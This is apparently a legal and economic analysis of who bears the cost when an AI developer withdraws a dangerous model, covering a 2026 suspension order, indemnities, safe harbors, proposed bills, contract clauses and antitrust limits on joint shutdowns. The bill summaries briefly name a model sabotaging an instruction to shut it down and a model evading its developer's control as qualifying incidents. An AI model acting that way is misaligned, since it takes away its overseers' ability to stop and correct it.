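Suppose the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm in total, while a shutdown would cost the developer and its customers together about $11 billion, including lost profits. Society would benefit from a shutdown if the chance of disaster was above about 1.1%. The developer would benefit only if the chance was above 5%, and removing its legal payouts would lower that threshold just to 4%. Most of the gap remains because the developer would not have to pay for most of the harm from the disaster.

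A company can lose far more by selling a dangerous product than by withdrawing it. Merck, for example, paid $4.85 billion to settle claims by people who had taken Vioxx. An AI developer might face less pressure to withdraw a dangerous model, because it is harder to trace a cyberattack or a pathogen to one model than to establish which drug a patient took.

### How forecasters and investors reacted in June 2026

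Anthropic's shares were not yet trading in June 2026, so investors' reaction to the suspension cannot be measured from a share price. The most detailed substitute is FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compares forecasts from before and after the order. The median forecast of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. FutureSearch reasoned that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order did not affect.

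The pessimistic forecasts changed much more. FutureSearch lowered its 10th-percentile estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion. It cut the chance of a listing before late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, mainly because Anthropic would have to disclose an active order to investors, and regulators might take longer with their review. It also raised the probability of a lasting conflict between Anthropic and the government from 10% to 22%.

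The $123 billion drop in the low estimate is about 100 times the revenue that the hypothetical developer loses in 19 days, because it reflects the risk of a long or repeated ban. When the government lifted the order, FutureSearch estimated that this reversed half to three-quarters of the damage to its pessimistic forecasts. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast.

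The suspension had no obvious effect on Anthropic's revenue either. Revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter, although both models were offline for most of the quarter's last three weeks. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but other causes explain this better. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also points to stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Claude models. Some customers may still have bought less because they feared another suspension, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of what the suspension cost it.

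Investors still worried about a shutdown. In September, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) reported that its contacts were concerned that the government might stop AI development after a larger cyberattack. Anthropic told investors that measures like the June restrictions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan reported that the company also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. If customers won promises of continued access to a particular model, the legal cost of withdrawing it would rise.

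### What developers say and do

No developer is publicly known to have kept a dangerous model running because it feared customers' claims. This is weak evidence that such claims don't deter shutdowns, since a company would be unlikely to announce that they had. The June suspension also reveals little about voluntary decisions, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

Anthropic told investors in its filings that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its computing commitments. Its safety policy allows it to pause developing its AI systems, according to AllMind, but a pause would make those payments harder to meet. Mowshowitz thinks the registration statement plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety.

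The expected cost of a shutdown may also influence what developers release. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported that the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" after the June order. OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. That hesitation would be useful if it led to better testing, but it could also delay a safe model if developers could not predict what would provoke an order.

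Competition makes a voluntary shutdown more expensive, because customers can move to a rival that keeps selling a similar model. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. If every developer had to withdraw models with the same dangerous ability, customers would have fewer alternatives, and each developer would lose fewer of them for good.

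## Could an indemnity or safe harbor remove the deterrent?

An *indemnity* is a promise by one party, here usually a government, to pay another's losses or liabilities. Customers can still claim, but the party that made the promise pays. A *safe harbor* is a legal rule that protects a party from liability if it meets set conditions. It normally ends customers' claims, so they bear the loss.

An indemnity or a safe harbor could make a developer more willing to withdraw a dangerous model. For the hypothetical developer with $60 billion in revenue, withdrawal became worthwhile at a 5% chance of danger, or 37% if customers could recover lost profits. Removing legal payouts lowered the threshold to 4% in both cases. American law already protects companies that obey some government orders, but it gives much less protection to a developer that acts on its own.

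### Protection for obeying an order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense contracts ahead of other work. Section 707 protects anyone who obeys an order under the Act from "damages or penalties for any act or failure to act" that results from obeying it, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

The Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976) shows how broad this protection can be. In the late 1960s, Douglas Aircraft delivered 90 jets to Eastern an average of 80 days late, and Eastern won about $24.6 million. Douglas blamed the Vietnam War. The government had asked aircraft suppliers to make military parts first and warned that it would issue formal orders if they refused. The head of a company that made landing gear for Douglas testified that serving Douglas first would have been better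 for business. But the trial judge told the jury to excuse only the delays that formal orders had caused.

The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It held that informal demands counted both under section 707 and under the contract, which excused delays caused by "any act of government". The court reasoned that if only formal orders counted, suppliers would insist on them and the military would lose time. Douglas did not have to show that the demands were unforeseeable, because the contract listed them, but it still had to show that they had caused the delays, which Eastern blamed on bad management.

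This reasoning would help a developer that withdrew a model because officials threatened to order it offline, but only if the Defense Production Act gave officials that power. The Act is mainly a way to get things made, although the Commerce Department's rules under it allow orders to stop producing an item. An order to give the military first use of a data center would fit the Act better. If a developer had to take a model offline to free the computers, section 707 should protect it from claims by the model's customers.

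Section 707 does not entitle a company to reimbursement for claims it pays anyway. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the government ordered for use in Vietnam, settled veterans' claims for $180 million. Two of them asked the government to cover their shares. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to, holding that section 707 provides immunity, not indemnity.

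The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for most economic sanctions, has a broader clause. Under that clause, nobody is liable for "anything done or omitted in good faith" in connection with carrying out the Act or in reliance on a direction issued under it.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read that clause broadly in *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* in April 2026. US sanctions bar banks from serving most people who live in Iran, but not Iranians who live in the United States. Bank of America regularly asked customers with Iranian citizenship to prove where they lived. In 2019, it sent one of them, Mohammad Nia, letters with wrong information about which documents he could reuse, then closed his account. Nia sued for discrimination and argued that the clause protects only what the sanctions rules require. The court disagreed. The bank had followed government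 guidance that permitted this kind of screening, and nothing suggested that it had made its mistake in bad faith.

A clause like this would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when it cut off American customers whom the government's order did not cover. Anthropic could have argued that a full shutdown was a good-faith way to comply. Its argument would have been a little weaker than the bank's, because there is no public evidence that officials had encouraged it to cut off Americans.

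The June order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appears to contain no equivalent clause. The gap is partly an accident. The previous export statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents then kept the export rules in force under the emergency powers act, so that act's good-faith clause applied. Congress did not include such a clause in the 2018 act. The Commerce Department's export rules still cite both the 2018 act and the emergency powers act, so a developer could argue that the old protection applies, but would be unwise to count on winning.

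The government could give a developer more certainty by issuing an order expressly under the emergency powers act. However, that act does not let the president restrict "informational materials", which is partly why judges blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Congress could more simply add a good-faith clause to the export statute.

### Who pays under existing protection schemes?

Congress has protected several dangerous or urgent activities from ordinary liability.

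| Scheme | Who is protected | What triggers it | Who pays the injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Nuclear plant operators and their suppliers | A nuclear accident | The operator's insurer, then the owners of all large reactors |
| Public Law 85-804 (1958) | Contractors doing unusually hazardous defense work | An indemnity clause in a federal contract | The contractor's insurer, then the government |
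| SAFETY Act (2002) | Sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology | An attack that the government classes as terrorism | The seller's insurer, up to a limit the government sets |
| PREP Act (2005) | Those who make, distribute or administer emergency vaccines and drugs | A declaration by the health secretary | A federal fund, for deaths and serious physical injuries |

These laws are useful models for dividing the cost of a shutdown, although they deal with harm caused by a product or activity rather than losses from a product becoming unavailable.

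Price-Anderson spreads the cost of a nuclear accident across the industry. Each large nuclear plant carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Large AI developers could share the cost of a shutdown in the same way. In the earlier example, the extra cost of substitutes came to about $350 million, or $70 million each for five developers. They would help pay for a rival's shutdown but would also gain some of its customers.

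The PREP Act's immunity covers business interruption, but the Act's compensation fund pays only for death and serious physical injury, so a business can lose its right to sue and get nothing in return. Even injured people have found the fund hard to use. By mid-2024 it had received more than 13,000 claims over Covid-19 products and paid only a small fraction of them.

Under the SAFETY Act, a company applies for protection before any attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews the technology and decides how much insurance the company must carry. An AI developer could similarly submit its shutdown plan for approval in advance, when officials have time to ask how hospitals would get notice and which substitute models would be ready.

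Public Law 85-804 already allows indemnities, but only for risks connected with a federal contract, so it would be hard to apply to the claims of a private bank or retailer. An agency could not promise to pay those claims on its own either, because federal law generally forbids open-ended promises of payment without permission from Congress.

Farming offers a closer precedent for paying someone to remove a danger. When avian flu reaches a poultry farm, the US Department of Agriculture has the flock killed and pays the farmer the value of the birds. It does not pay for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who delays reporting an outbreak loses money. It also does not cover income lost while the barns are empty. The department has paid more than $1 billion since 2022, some of it to farms that were infected more than once. In December 2024, it began requiring such farms to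 pass a biosecurity audit before paying them again.

An AI version could pay developers part of their lost revenue if they reported a danger early. This would encourage shutdowns more than a safe harbor would, because a shutdown costs a developer much more in lost revenue than in legal claims. But covering half of the hypothetical developer's $1.25 billion loss over 19 days would cost $625 million, and many taxpayers would object to giving that to a company worth $1 trillion.

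### What the Constitution allows

The Constitution leaves Congress a good deal of room to limit liability. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near planned nuclear plants challenged the Price-Anderson Act, which then limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. They argued that a bad accident could do far more damage and leave victims without compensation. A trial judge agreed, but the Supreme Court upheld the limit. It treated the Act as ordinary economic regulation and found it rational for Congress to limit liability so that private companies would build nuclear plants.

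The Court did not decide whether Congress must give people something in return for losing the right to sue. It found that Price-Anderson did so anyway. Victims got an assured fund, operators gave up some legal defenses, and Congress committed itself to further action if the money ran out.

A federal safe harbor for AI shutdowns would probably survive a constitutional challenge under *Duke Power*, since protecting the public from a dangerous model is at least as rational an aim as encouraging nuclear power. It would be more likely to survive if customers kept their right to a refund, because they would then get something in return for the claims they lost.

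Canceling claims that customers already have would be riskier. Courts can treat an existing legal claim as property, so a law that wiped out claims over a past shutdown could face a constitutional challenge. The Constitution also restricts states' power to interfere with existing contracts, so a state could more easily apply a safe harbor to contracts signed after the law took effect.

An American safe harbor would also have limited reach abroad. An arbitrator in Dublin applying Irish law to a French company's contract would not have to follow it.

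### AI bills in 2025 and 2026

No American bill publicly known by early December 2026 would protect a developer from customers' claims over a voluntary shutdown. The bill that deals most directly with shutdowns would not even protect a developer that obeys an order to shut down.

That bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House in July. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or killing at least ten people through unintended conduct. The company would have to tell users about the order where practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the department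 to reconsider, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Over 19 days, the fines could reach $380 million, more than the hypothetical developer's estimated $300 million in damages and legal fees. Fear of customers' claims would therefore be a poor reason to disobey. The bill provides no immunity, indemnity or compensation, so a company that complied would still have to rely on its contracts and the ordinary rules of force majeure to defeat those claims.

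The bill also gives little help before an incident, because the department could issue an order only after one had occurred. If a developer discovered that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but nobody had yet used it for that, the department might have no power to act under the bill. The developer could not then get an order to use as a defense against its customers.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard" in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) pointed to concerns about business continuity for customers. In *Who,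 If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

Other bills would protect developers from liability for harm that their models cause. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would do this for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. As introduced in February, it would protect only developers that had published a safety protocol and a report on the model and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some claims that arise when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish technical information about the models.

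The Illinois bill could make a voluntary shutdown less likely, because it would reduce what a developer could lose by keeping a dangerous model running. If the bill halved the hypothetical developer's expected loss from a disaster, the developer would shut the model down only when the chance of danger was above 10%, instead of 5%. The bill also requires the developer to follow its safety protocol only before release. A developer that discovered a danger later would keep its protection unless it acted recklessly or intentionally, and recklessness would be hard to prove if experts disagreed about the evidence.

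Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed the opposite. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. By making a disaster more expensive for the developer, the act could encourage shutdowns without changing customers' contracts.

Several broader proposals would affect shutdowns less directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years. Overriding AI laws would not normally remove a customer's claim for breach of contract, which depends on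 general contract law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### How a safe harbor for voluntary shutdowns could work

A safe harbor should require credible evidence of a sufficiently serious harm, such as test results that another team could repeat, but not proof that the model was dangerous. In the earlier example, society benefited from a shutdown if the chance of a $1 trillion disaster was above about 1.1%. A law that protected the developer only if danger was more likely than not would exclude most of the shutdowns worth encouraging.

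Lawmakers could borrow the definition of catastrophic risk in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill about safety rules for AI developers. The bill defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes information that is already public, but not information that people can get only from another AI model. A developer could therefore rely on the definition even if a competitor's model gave the same dangerous help.

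The threshold may be too high to cover some cyberattacks. A model that broke into dozens of companies and caused $40 million in damage would not meet it, although many people would want the developer to shut that model down.

The developer should also have to act in good faith, but that condition alone would not exclude much. In the Bank of America case, seven complaints to a regulator did not put the bank's good faith in doubt, given that it had served 67,000 Iranian citizens since 2016. A customer would also struggle to prove what an AI developer's executives believed. The law could make good faith easier to check by requiring a short written record of the decision that names the evidence and explains why a filter or restricted access would not be enough. In an emergency, the developer could have three days after the shutdown to write it.

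The developer could send that record to a government agency in confidence. It should not need the agency's approval before the shutdown, since waiting could leave a dangerous model running over a weekend. Notifying the agency would still discourage false claims, because lying to a federal agency is a crime. The *FRONTIER Act* would also create licensed organizations to assess the largest developers' safety practices, and one of these could review the evidence within two weeks.

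Choosing how long the protection should last is harder. If it ended after 30 days and customers could then claim damages, the developer would have a reason to bring the model back before it was safe. If it never ended, customers could be stuck in contracts for a service that might not return. One solution is to protect the developer from damages for as long as the danger lasts, but let customers end their contracts after 30 days, recover their prepaid fees and cancel any minimum spending commitment. An independent reviewer could check every few months whether the danger remained.

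A safe harbor should still require the developer to refund customers from the first day of a shutdown. A developer that could keep fees for a service it had switched off would save money by stopping, and so would have a reason to invent a danger. Requiring refunds would not weaken the safe harbor much, because the developer's lost revenue already includes them.

The safe harbor should cover only claims over the loss of the service. It should not protect a developer that lied to customers or investors, or one that injured patients by shutting the model down without notice when it could safely have waited a day. It also should not block claims by people the model had already harmed. Otherwise, a developer could escape liability for that harm by shutting the model down afterward.

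### Objections to a safe harbor

A safe harbor moves losses from a developer that made a dangerous model to customers who did nothing wrong. The change would be small for many customers, because standard contracts already leave them with most of the loss. If the safe harbor preserved refunds, the hypothetical insurance company would lose its $800,000 claim against OpenAI but get back $625,000 in fees, leaving it $175,000 worse off.

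The objection is much stronger for a customer that paid extra for guaranteed access to a named model. A safe harbor would take away the guarantee just when the customer needed it. Lawmakers could let companies contract out of the safe harbor, but then large customers would insist on doing so, and the developer would again face large claims. As a compromise, the law could let customers negotiate the right to recover the cost of a substitute but not lost profits. Those customers would still lose something they had paid for, though they could ask for a lower price in contracts signed after the law passed.

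Another objection is that careless developers would benefit most. A developer that skipped its safety tests is more likely to need an emergency shutdown, and a safe harbor would spare it part of the cost of its mistake. The law could protect only developers that had followed their published safety plans before release. But a careless developer's model is also the one that most urgently needs to come offline, and the developer may hesitate to shut it down without protection.

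Reducing the protection would be better than removing it. A developer that had skipped mandatory tests could be required to pay for substitutes but not for lost profits. It would also remain liable for fines and any harm the model had caused. Like the poultry farmers, it could be required to pass an audit before regaining full protection.

A developer could also present a commercial decision as a safety measure. If a model is losing money, or the developer wants the model's chips to train a new one, the developer could find a worrying test result, announce a shutdown and escape a year's worth of commitments. This risk is realistic because developers are short of computing capacity and safety tests of powerful models often find something worrying.

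Some conditions would discourage the pretense. The developer would have to stop using the model in its own products, and could keep it running internally only for safety research. It could not claim protection for a model that it had already planned to retire within six months. It would also have to release customers from their commitments to buy its other models, so it could not push them onto a more expensive one. A developer might still cheat, but a customer that found evidence could sue for the full loss.

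### Writing the protection into contracts

Without waiting for Congress, developers could write contracts that let them suspend a model for every customer, regardless of how each customer uses it, if they reasonably believe, on written evidence, that the model creates a serious risk to the public. OpenAI's 2023 terms came close to this before the company narrowed them.

If the contract gives the developer a right to suspend the model, using that right properly is not a breach, so the customer has no damages to claim. The developer would still have to use the right honestly, because American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts. A liability cap, by contrast, matters only after the developer has broken a promise.

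Customers would reasonably want something in return. The clause could promise:

- notice as early as safety allows, with the reason for the suspension
- a prorated refund, and a matching cut in any minimum spending commitment
- access to an earlier or different model at no higher price
- a right to leave without penalty after 14 days
- no protection for the developer if it keeps selling the same model to others

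In most respects, these terms would be better for the hypothetical insurance company than Anthropic's current contract. The company would get a refund without having to prove a breach. If the developer supplied an adequate older model, the company might also lose much less profit. Keeping an older model ready costs the developer money, but probably less than losing customers to a rival.

Contracts can also protect a developer in places an American statute cannot reach, although a British court could refuse to enforce a standard clause it found unreasonable. But they cannot protect the developer from claims by people who never signed them, such as a clinic's patients. A cloud company that resells the model would need the same clause in its contracts with customers, or it could owe them money it could not recover from the developer.

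Adding the clause to every contract would also take time, because many large customers have contracts that run for a year or more. A developer may fear losing customers to a competitor that does not reserve the same right. Developers could remove that risk by all adopting the clause, but an agreement among them to insist on it could be illegal. In 1930 the U.S. Supreme Court held that ten film companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract with compulsory arbitration. A trade association could safely publish a model clause if each developer remained free to ignore it.

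### When rivals agree to stop together

If developers shut down their models jointly, customers couldn't move to a rival that still sold an equally dangerous one. But the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors that agree to sell less. Customers who prove a violation can recover three times their loss. If a joint shutdown made customers pay $300 million more for other models, the developers could owe $900 million, and customers could collect all of it from any one developer.

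Good intentions are not a reliable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body banned its members from competing on price because it believed that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had decided in favor of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

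AI developers could argue that their case is different. The engineers restricted price competition across a whole profession, whereas the developers would be withdrawing particular products because of specific test results. A judge might well accept a two-week pause that covered only models with a proven flaw. An agreement to stop training better models for a year would be much harder to defend. But the developers would not know whether their agreement was legal until after they had stopped, and possibly after years of litigation.

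Developers have safer ways to get a similar result. One developer can publish its evidence and withdraw its model, and the others can each decide alone whether to follow. Companies can usually share technical information about a danger if they don't discuss prices or sales plans. They can also jointly ask the government to order everyone to stop, because antitrust law generally protects such requests.

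Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more direct protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, the president can approve agreements between companies after finding a possible direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. They also have a defense against breach-of-contract claims if action under the agreement during an emergency mainly caused the breach, though they must still do what they can to limit the other side's losses.

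Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is probably the closest thing in current law to a safe harbor for voluntary shutdowns. The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include preparing for emergencies such as pandemics, according to Legal Sidebar's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). Developers could agree in advance on which test results would require withdrawing a model, and then withdraw any model that produced them. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the U.S. Code exempts sections 707 and 708.

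The protection used to be broader. The original 1950 law gave companies antitrust immunity for anything the president asked them to do under such an agreement, and the government approved 30 agreements within a year. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense that companies must prove in court (White & Case, 2020). The FTC, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, now helps develop and monitor the agreements.

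These safeguards take time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used an agreement under section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but it took effect only in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. AI developers would therefore need an approved agreement before they discovered a dangerous model. They would also need separate advice in Europe, because section 708 is not a defense to a claim under EU competition law.
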